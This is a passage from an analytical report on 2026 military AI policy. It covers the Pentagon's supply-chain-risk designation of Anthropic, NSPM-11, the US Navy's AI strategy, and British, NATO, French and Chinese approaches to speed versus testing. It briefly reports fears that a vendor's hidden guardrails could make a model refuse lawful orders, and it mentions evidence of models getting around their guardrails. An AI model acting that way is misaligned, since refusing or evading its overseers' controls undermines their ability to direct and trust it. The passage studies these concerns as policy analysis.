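Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, already supplied the department. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the later appeals opinion, reports that the company had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and demanded that the company agree by the 27th to all lawful uses. Anthropic refused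 on the 26th.

Hegseth responded by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a contractor over risks such as spying or sabotage. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove the company's products within 180 days. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the department also cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using it as a subcontractor.

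The government's main reason is that it distrusts Anthropic. According to the legal site Lawfare, the government argues that Anthropic might build undisclosed guardrails into its products to carry out its private view of morality, and that these could endanger soldiers and civilians. The government's lawyer told the appeals court in May that the Pentagon had chosen the designation over a milder measure because it had to act quickly, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

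The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed a brief on the government's side, makes a broader version of the case. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that decisions about the conduct of war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. This is a serious point about reliability, because a commander whose software will not carry out an order during a battle has a problem whatever the vendor's motives.

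Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, a report for the Associated Press, writes that Anthropic refused because it worried about its products' use in mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. In court, its lawyer argued that a government that distrusts a model can stop buying it. The company objects to the penalty, saying that Hegseth punished it for its views and gave it no chance to respond first. It also points out that the department wanted to keep using Claude for up to six months while forbidding other contractors to use it, which is hard to reconcile with Claude being a danger.

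Because Hegseth had used two statutes, the case went to two courts, which disagreed. In California, Judge Rita Lin permanently blocked one designation on 27 August. She found unlawful retaliation and a denial of due process but left the department free to choose another vendor by lawful means, the trade news site MeriTalk reports. In Washington, the appeals court had refused in April to suspend the other designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the department's AI supply during a war.

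On 25 September the Washington court ruled for the department by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that it "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model doing work the department considered necessary. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the May hearing she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The ruling lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude and keep it out of defence work.

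Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably rehear the case. Morse bases this on three major cases since 2018 in which the same court reversed rulings that favoured the executive, which is a short record to forecast from.

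Whoever wins, the "any lawful use" clause changes who can set a safety limit. A supplier's terms of use were among the few limits that the department could not waive by itself. Once a company gives them up, only the law and the department's own rules remain, and the Barrier Removal Board can waive many of those rules. Lawful use is also a different standard from reliable use, since a classifier that misses one ambulance in twenty may still be legal to buy.

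Some suppliers may keep their limits in another form. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon shortly after the break with Anthropic. The Decoder reports that OpenAI cites red lines similar to Anthropic's but relies on contractual and technical safeguards to enforce them.

Remarks at the hearing also provided a good argument for testing, though apparently unintentionally. Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Both descriptions fit every rival's large models about as well as they fit Claude. If unpredictability justifies excluding one supplier, it is hard to see why the department should accept imperfect alignment from the others for the sake of speed.

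### What NSPM-11 adds

On 5 June President Trump signed the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), or NSPM-11, which replaced President Biden's NSM-25. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, says the Biden memorandum burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and left the armed forces dependent on single vendors.

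Much of NSPM-11 continues the January policy. Agencies must eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and offer the most advanced models to national security staff "without delay". But they must also assure that all the AI they adopt is "designed to be reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". (A steerable system is one whose objectives people can shape.) They must also carry out "rigorous security and functionality measures", including TEVV.

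Those requirements are mandatory and cover every system, which is more than Hegseth asked for in January. But they leave agencies some latitude. Engineers can try to design a controllable system and fail, and the White House sets no failure rate above which an agency must stop. The public text also does not define "rigorous".

Much of the memorandum's assurance section is about suppliers. No company or enemy may have the ability to disable an AI system that American forces depend on, degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Assurance therefore means partly that the AI works and partly that nobody can take it away. The rule should also improve safety by stopping a supplier from quietly replacing a model the military has tested with one it hasn't.

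Agencies must also, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. An agency head can make an exception for at most a year and must report it in writing to two of the president's assistants within 30 days. The public rules for these exceptions are stricter than those for the January board when it waives a testing requirement.

The orders on assurance gave officials until 3 September, 90 days after the signing, to issue a policy on governing AI in national security systems and draw up a plan for computing that should include an AI test range. By 3 October, the secretary of war and the intelligence agencies had to develop a joint strategy for risk management and assurance and submit standardised TEVV methods. Standard methods would be an improvement because two agencies that test the same model could compare their results. However, the president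 did not tell agencies to wait for the methods before fielding AI systems.

Under the memorandum, agencies "shall prioritize" research into technologies that make AI reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, but the White House does not specify a budget for it.

### Conflict or division of labour?

| | January memorandum | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| New models | Ready to deploy within 30 days of public release | Available "without delay"; faster procurement due within 120 days |
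| Testing | "Test and evaluation" in a list of things to speed up or clear away | "Rigorous" TEVV; standard methods due within 120 days |
| Behaviour of the AI | Slowness is a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment" | Reliable, robust, steerable and controllable by design |
| Waivers | A monthly board may waive non-statutory requirements | Up to a year, for contracts with disfavoured companies, with written reports |
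| Metrics | Speed, cycle time, usage, mission impact, objectivity | None specified |

Commentators disagree about what the June memorandum means. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a "decisive shift" from governance first to adoption first. The journal's staff note that the White House kept the earlier language on human accountability but dropped several layers of pre-deployment review. They think the memorandum rests on an assumption that speed and safety can be "parallel processes rather than sequential gates", with soldiers using a system while testers are still evaluating it instead of waiting until it passes. EPIC is harsher and accuses the White House of paying "lip service" to rights while providing no framework to protect them.

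Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a "more cautious, custodial stance" in the TEVV language and in an executive order of 2 June that sets up voluntary government review of the most advanced models before release. He attributes the administration's shift to several developments, including the dispute with Anthropic, evidence of models getting around their guardrails, and the ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to find flaws in computer code.

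The two sides differ partly because they use different baselines. Klare compares June 2026 with Trump's 2025 policies, which required officials to dismantle barriers, while the other two compare it with NSM-25. The administration can have become more cautious since 2025 and still be less cautious than its predecessor.

The details of Klare's case are weaker, though. He counts the power to end contracts among the new restraints, but it mostly restrains companies that want to limit what the armed forces do. He also counts a ban on "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance, which adds little to existing law. Without these two provisions, his argument about military AI rests largely on the testing clauses.

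On paper the two memoranda are fairly compatible. Hegseth's January memorandum sets how fast officials must deploy models, while the White House memorandum sets the standard those models must meet, so an official can obey both by testing fast. If they conflict, the president's memorandum takes precedence, and it requires Hegseth to bring all relevant policies into line with it. However, Trump did not cancel the January memorandum, and officials have the same few weeks between a model's release and its deployment to satisfy both.

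The 2026 documents give speed most of the advantages over assurance. Officials report on speed every month, the funding rules reward systems that people use, and a board meets regularly to clear obstacles. The assurance orders set deadlines for producing documents but include no metric. When a test runs late, a programme manager has more to lose by waiting than by fielding the system. "Speed over caution" is therefore the better description of the rules as they stood in the summer of 2026. The testing methods could change that if they include pass marks and are mandatory.

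### Which ordered documents have appeared?

The speed projects are easier to see than the assurance projects. The Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO, says it has launched Agent Network with the Indo-Pacific Command and plans to deploy "initial targeting agents within the first year". In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks. The Decoder reports that GenAI.mil had 1.5 million daily users in June, up from 80,000 at its launch in December. The Pentagon has since renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Navy CTO*.

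On the assurance side, the department does not appear to have published an updated Directive 3000.09 by early December, three months after the deadline. It is harder to tell whether the agencies met the October deadline for the testing methods, because they had to submit these to a presidential assistant and the national cyber director, with publication to follow only "where appropriate". A count of published documents may therefore somewhat understate work on assurance, since a ministry has good reasons to publicise a new tool but keep quiet about how it looks for weaknesses.

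### How the Navy passes the ranking down

The services' guidance to their own people is better evidence. In July Hung Cao, the acting secretary of the Navy, approved a seven-page "Strategy to Weaponize Data and Artificial Intelligence" for the Navy and Marine Corps. Like Hegseth, he wants a "wartime footing", on which "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", as GovCIO Media & Research quotes the strategy. That sentence reached the fleet unchanged, more than a month after the president called for steerable, controllable AI.

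Navy staff had worked on the strategy for over a year, so they probably wrote much of it before June. They were still adding to it in 2026, though, since Hegseth's ranking dates only from January. The wartime language is also based on actual combat more than usual. DefenseScoop's *SECNAV Hung Cao unveils plan for Navy* (2026) reports that Cao's foreword credits the fleet with stopping hundreds of missiles and drones that Iran and groups it backs launched this year.

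The Navy's main metric is "mean time to effect", the time from capturing new data to a military response based on it. Suppose a destroyer records an unfamiliar drone at 8 a.m., and by 8 p.m. the fleet has software that recognises it, so the time to effect is twelve hours. If engineers spent five of those hours checking that the software doesn't also fire on fishing boats, skipping the check would cut the figure to seven hours, and the metric wouldn't measure the added risk to the boats.

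The Navy's five-stage cycle, which runs from collecting data to using it in combat, includes testing in the last stage, alongside "employing effects". In that stage, sailors and marines receive the update, and their experience feeds back into the first stage. Testing and fielding an update in the same stage may be the only practical approach for a navy under missile attack, which needs updates in time to protect its ships. It makes less sense for systems that the Navy will use in peacetime or has months to prepare, and the published accounts of the strategy do not mention a slower track for those.

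The strategy also changes who accepts risk. The Department of the Navy's *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data* (2026) announces that it will "push risk determinations to the lowest level". A local officer may well know the waters, the crew and the enemy better than an office in Washington does, but is unlikely to know how a language model behaves on inputs unlike its training data, or to have a test team to ask. The Navy plans to double its number of qualified data engineers, data scientists and AI engineers by late 2029. Some of them may test systems, but the target doesn't require it.

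Cao also wants an "AI War Council" in place by the end of December 2026. It will rank projects, allocate resources and "pre-authorize wartime modifications" to the rules on data sharing, classification and the deployment of AI. The US Navy intends to approve in advance some of the kinds of changes that Ukraine and Israel made only once they were at war, when they loosened their rules. Officials can think more clearly about such changes before a war, but they will be approving them before they know which models the fleet will use or how well those models have performed in tests.

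## How do Britain, France and NATO combine ambition with assurance?

Pete Hegseth tells his department that moving too slowly is the bigger risk. Britain has argued since 2022 that a ministry doesn't have to choose between speed and responsibility, because acting responsibly is also the quickest way to adopt AI. In its strategy, the UK Ministry of Defence calls its approach "the best way of ensuring fast-paced, effective and innovative AI adoption". NATO makes a similar argument, while France adds a third aim, control over its own technology.

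### How responsibility is supposed to speed adoption

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), a short policy statement that accompanied the strategy, argues that project teams with clear rules can find and fix legal, ethical and safety problems early, which gives them "the confidence to explore the full potential of the technology". The ministry also needs AI firms and universities, which want to know that they are working with a responsible customer. It expects to innovate more slowly if it loses the goodwill of these partners, its own personnel or its allies.

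Suppose a small company writes software that spots mines in sonar images. Its engineers want to know what the navy will use it for, how often it may fail and who is responsible for mistakes. If the ministry already has rules on these questions, the company gets answers in a week. Otherwise, a lawyer may raise the same questions ten months later and stop the project.

This is plausible, and the ministry could check it by counting the projects that stalled over an unanswered legal question or the suppliers that refused to bid, but neither text gives such figures. The argument also leaves out the time that testing takes. Clear rules can save time, but a company that knows exactly which trials its mine detector must pass still has to run them.

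### Where the ministry admits a cost

In its strategy, the UK Ministry of Defence is less optimistic about testing. AI is harder to assure than ordinary software, partly because engineers often cannot explain a system's decisions, and the ministry calls this "a significant risk to delivering our strategic objectives". It treats safety and speed as competing goals, and wants to "strike the right risk balance" between systems that are safe, robust and effective and delivery "at the pace of relevance", which for some algorithms means hours.

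Britain's Ministry of Defence follows a principle from British safety engineering that risks should be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). A team must keep reducing a risk until the burden of the next reduction would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Delay counts as a burden, and in wartime it may be a very large one. ALARP can therefore justify six months of trials or six hours, depending on how much harm the ministry thinks waiting would cause.

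The ministry is also inconsistent about how much risk it will accept. In one chapter, it says it must be "prepared to tolerate increased risk". In another, it tells suppliers that military work may call for a lower tolerance of risk than commercial work, for example in acceptable failure rates. The two passages are compatible if the first is about projects that don't succeed and the second is about systems that fail in use. But the ministry doesn't make this distinction, so a manager under pressure can quote whichever passage supports the decision they prefer.

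The policy statement requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That may mean a person supervising in real time or limits that people set beforehand. The UK Ministry of Defence writes that always insisting on real-time supervision could be "an unnecessary and inappropriate constraint on operational performance". Its example is a ship that may have to fire at incoming hypersonic missiles before anyone could react. The example is persuasive but easy, since little else at sea looks like a hypersonic missile. It doesn't help much with a drone that has to distinguish fighters from civilians in a village.

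The ministry shows its order of priority most clearly when it compares AI with electricity. It argues that planners of a new system start with what they want it to do and deal with electrical safety during design and manufacture. It wants to treat AI the same way and avoid "early self-imposed limitations", which could soon be out of date.

The analogy with electricity is weak because engineers know how electricity fails and have fuses and standards for it, whereas the ministry says that AI presents "fundamentally different" testing challenges. A team that postpones the safety question may find out, after spending most of its budget, that nobody can assure its system. By then it has strong reasons to field the system anyway, as the Osprey's managers did when testing threatened their funding deadline.

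The ministry does put the law and having a named person in charge ahead of ambition. It promises always to obey the law, accepts that some ideas "may prove impossible to deliver in a safe and responsible manner", and forbids deployment without clear lines of responsibility. The last of its five ethical principles (human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability) requires systems to be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure", although the acceptable failure rate is open to negotiation.

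In its chapter on international policy, the ministry says there must be no "race to the bottom" and warns that some capabilities will malfunction if states compromise safety "in the rush to field" them. Yet it describes the "immediate challenge" as ensuring that ethical issues and related policies "do not impede" legitimate development. In 2022, at least, the ministry seems to have worried more that Britain would be too cautious than that it would move too fast.

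In Britain's Ministry of Defence, the second permanent secretary oversaw the ethical framework for AI and also drove AI activity across the ministry, jointly with the vice chief of the defence staff. The ethics panel that advised this official had no power to make decisions. It had met three times by June 2022 and had played no part in the ministry's policies on lethal autonomous weapons or AI safety. Physical safety had stronger protection, because a separate Defence Safety Authority sets and enforces regulations.

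### From the strategy to the spending plan

The UK Ministry of Defence meant to refresh the strategy after two years. In November 2024 it instead issued JSP 936, a binding directive that turned the ethical principles into rules. *JSP 936 Part 1* lets units phase in these rules so that they do not "inadvertently handicap" research and development.

Britain's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 called for a digital "targeting web" to connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons, with a minimum version in 2026 and the full web in 2027, according to *AI and defence insights from the Strategic Defence Review 2025*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon. Such a web makes testing more important, because one classifier that mistakes ambulances for lorries could pass the error to every weapon on the network.

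The ministry's main addition on safety that year was a new group of officials. UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI* reports that each major organisation in the ministry has appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee compliance with the ethical principles. In introducing the officers' first report, *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), the ministry describes a "dual mission" to adopt cutting-edge technology and to keep its use within the principles and the law. That description is more candid than the 2022 claim, because two missions can conflict.

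The tone had changed again by June 2026, when the defence secretary and four senior colleagues told staff in an open letter that "we must adopt and exploit AI faster than our adversaries" or lose operational advantage (UK Ministry of Defence, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence*, 2026). They announced a Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce to work on intelligence, the electromagnetic environment, planning and swarms of uncrewed systems. They also asked for a cultural shift away from "scepticism and occasional use of AI", with AI objectives for every civil servant and AI in every major exercise.

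In the letter, the leaders still make using AI "responsibly and ethically" a condition, but they don't repeat the argument that responsibility makes adoption faster. They promise to develop a "legal and ethical framework for the use of AI", the last of eleven actions under "People and Culture". The ministry already published an ethical framework in 2022 and a binding directive in 2024, so the promise is odd unless the leaders think these no longer suit current models.

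The letter's attack on scepticism is also a problem for safety, because an analyst who doubts a model's output is one of the few checks on it once it is in service. It would have been better to ask staff to learn when to doubt a model.

Its main new idea on assurance is to work with the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, and explore tools that can "rapidly evaluate any model, from any supplier for any task". If the institute succeeded, this would be the best evidence yet for the 2022 claim, because good tests would no longer take long. But a test that works for every task is likely to resemble the general benchmarks that Khlaaf and Myers West criticise. The commitment is also only to "explore" such tools. The leaders promised a new "Defence Strategic Approach to AI" with actions and dates, but the ministry does not appear to have published it by early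 December.

The Defence Investment Plan of 2026 funds the ambition. It sets total defence spending at £298 billion over four years, according to Thales (2026), a defence company that wants to sell "trusted AI" to the ministry. Of this, over $6.6 billion will go to autonomous systems by 2030, according to *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026), an article on the national security site War on the Rocks. That is less than 2 per cent of the total, though it leaves out AI in aircraft, ships and offices. The figure also doesn't show how much the ministry will spend on testing, since the budget for a new drone normally includes some trials.

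Andy Burnham, who became prime minister over the summer, has since added two partnerships. On 24 August Britain became the first foreign partner with access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, where it can train military AI on battlefield data. This could make British systems safer as well as quicker to build, because combat data contains the smoke, jamming and camouflage that peacetime trials tend to miss. Testers would need to keep some of the data out of training, or they would only be checking whether a system can recognise images it has already seen. They would also need different data to test systems for use in other wars.

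The partnership with the United States, announced on 22 September, covers AI for defence, the two forces' ability to operate together and the protection of critical infrastructure. It deepens a dependence that already worries some British policymakers, who talk about American "kill switches". In the June letter, the ministry's leaders had also asked for Washington's help in getting access to the most advanced American models. NSPM-11 stops suppliers from being able to disable AI that American forces rely on, but doesn't extend that protection to the British army. A decision in another country could therefore deprive a British commander of a thoroughly tested system.

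### NATO's six principles

NATO's first AI strategy, from October 2021, commits the alliance and its members to six principles for any AI they develop or consider for deployment.

| Principle | What the allies commit to |
|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Development and use in line with national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law "as applicable" |
| Responsibility and accountability | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care", with clear human responsibility |
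| Explainability and traceability | Systems that are "appropriately understandable and transparent" |
| Reliability | Well-defined uses, with testing and assurance for those uses throughout a system's life |
| Governability | The ability to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or switch off a system that misbehaves |
| Bias mitigation | "Proactive steps" to minimise unintended bias |

Reliability and governability are the most useful of NATO's principles because an inspector could check them. For instance, an army that has tested a tank classifier only in daylight would have to test it again before using it at night. But NATO lets allies run these tests under "NATO and/or national certification procedures", so each government can approve its own systems. NATO calls the principles "a baseline for Allies", and some allies already had principles of their own. The word "appropriate"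 made it easier for thirty governments to agree, since each can decide what is appropriate.

Simona Soare of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, quoted in Army Technology, found that some NATO allies wanted more detailed principles, while others feared that too much emphasis on norms would give rivals the advantage. Soare also pointed out that the strategy had no dedicated funding.

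NATO released its revised AI strategy at the Washington summit on 10 July 2024. The strategy aims to speed up the use of AI "in a safe and responsible way" (NATO, 2024). Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) notes that only a summary was public at the time, and that it made generative AI a priority. In the summary, NATO calls it vital to use the new technologies, where applicable, "as soon as possible". It also calls the safety concerns "significant, particularly for military use", though its direct response is to influence international norms. The repetition in NATO's call to "accelerate the responsible adoption of AI capabilities in a responsible manner" suggests that several governments helped draft the text.

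The main new idea on safety is shared testing. The allies want to set up the "key elements" of an alliance-wide TEVV system, based on test centres affiliated with DIANA, NATO's agency for working with start-ups. NATO would first identify existing laboratories, skilled testers and certification bodies, then recommend a baseline of good practice. Small members would gain most. Latvia, for instance, could rely on German test results for a drone that both countries buy, as long as the two armies agree on what counts as a pass.

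NATO's goals for adopting AI are firmer than its goals for testing it. The allies want "measurable steps" to put AI into their forces through NATO's defence planning process, which sets targets for each member. The testing goals have no comparable mechanism.

DIANA's network had grown to 182 test centres in 28 countries by March 2024, according to NATO's overview *Innovation and technology* (updated November 2026). The centres serve start-ups in many fields, so the number is a poor measure of how much military AI has been tested. A separate NATO range in Latvia began its first TEVV campaign for uncrewed systems in March 2026. The allies' 2025 Rapid Adoption Action Plan aims to bring new products into service within 24 months and encourages governments to "accept risk".

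### What can NATO require?

NATO can give orders to its own staff, agencies and commands, which it calls the NATO Enterprise, but it can mostly only persuade its members. For example, the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, which NATO (2022) set up to put the six principles into practice, was to write a certification standard that NATO's own bodies must follow once it exists. Governments may take up the board's advice "on a voluntary basis".

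Even for NATO's own bodies, the standard would certify a process. A team could pass by documenting who approved its data and how it handled complaints, without showing that its classifier finds 95 out of 100 tanks. Teams also assess themselves against the principles. The board must not "raise unnecessary barriers to adopting AI at the speed of relevance", an instruction that gives anyone who dislikes a proposed test a strong argument against it.

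The *Alliance Digital Strategy* of January 2026 uses network access as a cleverer way to bind members. NATO (2026) "advised and strongly encouraged" governments to follow the strategy, but made it mandatory for any country that joins the shared networks for NATO-led operations.

So far the alliance has used this leverage mainly to make systems work together. The digital strategy says that the wide use of AI "shall be promoted and accelerated, with consideration for" the principles of responsible use. That wording is weaker than the allies' 2021 commitment to ensure that their AI would accord with those principles. The strategy's performance indicators include the gains from adopting AI and the integration of security and privacy controls, but not failure rates.

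NATO has more say over the systems it runs itself. *Strategy and AI, Part I* (Military Strategy Magazine, 2026) reports that the alliance declared its version of the Maven Smart System fully operational at Allied Command Operations in August 2026, after extensive testing. About 550 people used it in exercises at NATO's Joint Warfare Centre. Such exercises are a reasonable test of whether a headquarters can work with the software, but a weaker test of how the software performs when an enemy feeds it false data.

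### Sovereignty as France's third aim

France takes part in all of this as a NATO member, but its own policy starts from a different worry, which is depending on others for AI. The armed forces ministry's AI Task Force report of September 2019 presents AI as a technology France must master to avoid this. The ministry plans to use AI in areas ranging from intelligence and planning to maintenance and health care. It also committed itself to following international law, keeping sufficient human control and ensuring that commanders always remain responsible.

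Florence Parly, then France's armed forces minister, ruled out giving life-and-death decisions to a fully autonomous machine beyond all human control. In 2021 the ministry's ethics committee took a more precise position, rejecting fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepting partly autonomous ones under conditions, including limits that a human commander sets. This is close to the British position, which also avoids requiring a person to approve every shot.

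The French institutions are more distinctive. In 2024 Parly's successor, Sébastien Lecornu, created a single agency for defence AI, AMIAD, which reports to the minister and has a planned budget of about €300 million a year. It is meant to develop AI for the armed forces and give France sovereign control of it. The British strategy of 2022 put no single person or body in charge of AI, and the British letter of 2026 includes a request for help in getting American models.

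Sovereignty can slow deployment. If the best model is American, a French unit that waits for a domestic one will have a worse tool, or no tool, in the meantime. But sovereignty more often helps than hinders assurance. Testers who hold the model on their own computers can freeze a version, study how it fails and run the same trials a year later, without the risk that a supplier will replace it overnight. Domestic models still need testing, because they can mistake an ambulance for a lorry as easily as foreign ones can.

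In practice, French control is partial. AMIAD's supercomputer lets the ministry process classified data on French soil, but Orange and the American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise supplied it, and it runs on Nvidia chips. The ministry has had more success with software. In January 2026 it announced a framework agreement with Mistral AI, a French developer, for models that run on French infrastructure under AMIAD's supervision. These newer contracts and machines show more about independence and speed than about how reliable a model must be before soldiers use it.

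### Does responsibility help adoption?

In a sharp recent critique of the British approach, Cole and Wilkinson argue under the heading "Full Integration, No Brakes" that rapid investment "may undermine the security it is supposed to deliver" unless the government adds guardrails, such as mandatory testing and openness about how it puts its policies into practice.

They point to recent wars in Iran and Ukraine. An American strike on a school in Iran allegedly relied on outdated data. An algorithm reportedly identified the target, and human oversight failed to catch the mistake. In July 2026 a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians, reportedly the first documented deaths of that kind in the war. Both cases support the argument that haste can lead to civilian deaths. Neither involved British forces, and neither shows whether safeguards make adoption faster.

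The UK government does not appear to have answered Cole and Wilkinson directly. In the nearest thing to an answer, the older *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee*, ministers warned that adversaries may use AI in ways that are "malign, unsafe and unethical". They promised to work with allies on norms, but norms for other states would not have caught an error like the one in the Iran strike.

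The record on speed doesn't support the simple form of the British claim. The Pentagon gave AI to more than a million daily users within months while it was removing checks. A parliamentary committee told Britain, which took more care over principles, that it was not moving fast enough, according to Forces News' *Britain to pursue ethical approach with deployment of AI on the battlefield*. The committee wanted better digital infrastructure, data management and skills, so ethics probably wasn't what held the ministry back, but it wasn't enough to make the ministry fast either.

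There is better evidence for the narrower claim that common standards help allies use AI-enhanced intelligence. Breaking Defense's *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel* (2026) quotes Major General Paul Lynch, who directs NATO's intelligence policy, as saying in May 2026 that the path to an allied advantage in intelligence "runs primarily through governance". Someone in his role can be expected to hold that view, but there is a clear practical reason for it. A Polish analyst who receives a satellite picture labelled by a British model needs to know how often the model is wrong. Without a common standard, the analyst has to check the picture by hand, so the AI saves no time.

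*Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that recent reforms have made British procurement faster but may not have addressed the problems specific to AI. It takes specialist judgement to tell whether an AI product works, and a ministry without it may just buy the wrong software sooner. CSIS recommends that the ministry become a better-informed customer and help build a market of trusted suppliers and assurance services.

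The British claim is right about clear rules, common standards and people who can judge a product, all of which save time later, but it is much less convincing about testing. A classifier that needs a month of trials in snow will reach the brigade a month later, however much the public trusts the ministry.

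## What do China and Russia publish about military AI, and for whom?

Chinese and Russian diplomats publish promises about human control, while their countries' planners publish goals for modernisation, mostly in separate documents. Britain, France and NATO put their ambitions and safety promises in the same documents, so readers can weigh them against each other. Neither China nor Russia has made public how its commanders should choose when the promises and goals conflict.

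### Five documents in place of a strategy

China has not published a defence AI strategy. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), notes that by June 2024 the People's Liberation Army (PLA) had released no official guidance on how it would fight with AI. None appears to have come out since. The PLA probably has internal plans, given how much AI it is trying to buy, but outsiders can't read them.

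The key term in Chinese texts is "intelligentization" (智能化, *zhinenghua*), the last of three overlapping phases of modernisation. Mechanization gives an army modern machinery, informatization connects that machinery with networks and data, and intelligentization adds AI and related technologies. In 2017 Xi Jinping told the PLA to speed up intelligentization, but official definitions remain, in Bresnick's words, "purposefully vague".

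Most of what outsiders know about China's official position comes from five public documents. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the first, a plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan is mostly about the economy, but in one passage the cabinet asks for AI to support "command and decision-making, military deduction, defense equipment, and other applications", in a translation quoted in *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026). The Chinese term translated as "military deduction", 军事推演, means wargaming.

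The second document is China's defence white paper of July 2019. Its official English edition reads "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", but the Chinese phrase, 初现端倪, is more tentative and means that the first signs have appeared. The government also conceded in it that the PLA lagged far behind the world's leading armed forces.

The next two are diplomatic documents. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* in 2021, and the State Council Information Office published *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* in 2025. The last is the current five-year plan, *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年（2026－2030年）规划纲要*, which the National People's Congress approved in March 2026.

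| Year | Document | Issued by | Main readers | What it asks of the PLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | National AI plan | State Council | Ministries, provinces, companies | Broad goals for AI in defence |
| 2019 | Defence white paper | State Council Information Office | Foreign governments, Chinese public | Nothing specific |
| 2021 | Position paper on military AI | Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Diplomats at the UN | Nothing specific |
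| 2025 | Arms control white paper | State Council Information Office | Major powers, developing countries | Nothing specific |
| 2026 | 15th five-year plan | National People's Congress | Ministries, local governments, armed forces | Priorities up to 2030 |

The PLA answers to the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, and not to the cabinet. Neither the foreign ministry nor the information office can give it orders, so their publications are weak evidence of what the PLA is required to do.

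### What China tells other governments

Li Song, China's disarmament ambassador, presented the position paper in Geneva on 13 December 2021, at a review conference of the UN convention that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The state news agency Xinhua (2021) reports that Li called the paper China's first proposal for regulating military AI.

In the paper, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs asks all countries, "especially major countries", to "refrain from seeking absolute military advantage". An army could seek a large advantage over the United States, or a crushing one over Taiwan, and still deny seeking an absolute one. The ministry doesn't propose a way to measure the difference.

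It is more specific about weapons, which it says "must be under human control". It adds that "efforts must be made to ensure human suspension at any time", meaning that people should be able to halt a weapon whenever they want. This is close to NATO's principle of governability, although the ministry requires only efforts to ensure it. It also calls on states to "avoid the premature use of technologies that may cause serious consequences". Pete Hegseth, who considers moving too slowly the bigger risk, told the Pentagon nearly the opposite.

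The paper does badly on the five questions that distinguish firm clauses from soft ones. It is addressed to "countries" in general and contains no deadlines or requests for measurement.

The 2025 white paper repeats most of these positions in a short section on military AI. In the official English edition, the State Council Information Office wants all relevant weapons to be "under human control to prevent unauthorized actions". The Chinese wording is 始终处在人类控制之下, which Mokry translates as under human control "at all times" in *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* (2025). The English edition leaves out 始终 ("always"), so a diplomat who reads only English sees a weaker promise than Beijing made in Chinese.

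In other places, the English is blunter than the Chinese. The Chinese text blames the world's arms races on 个别国家, which Mokry points out could mean one country or several. The translators wrote "a certain country" every time, which in context can only mean the United States.

The information office says the purpose of human control is to prevent "unauthorized actions", and its chapter on nuclear weapons stresses that units carry out the Central Military Commission's orders exactly. Leaders who want to command every unit have reason to fear a weapon that acts without orders. The promise of human control may therefore be sincere even if it has little to do with concern for civilians.

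In the official English text, Beijing says that "human beings rather than weapons should be the decisive element" in who wins a war. This is a claim about morale and manpower, much the same as one Mao Zedong made in 1938, and it does not settle who must approve a strike. *Disarmament with Chinese Characteristics*, a critique from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, overstates it as Beijing insisting that humans must remain the ultimate decision-makers in war.

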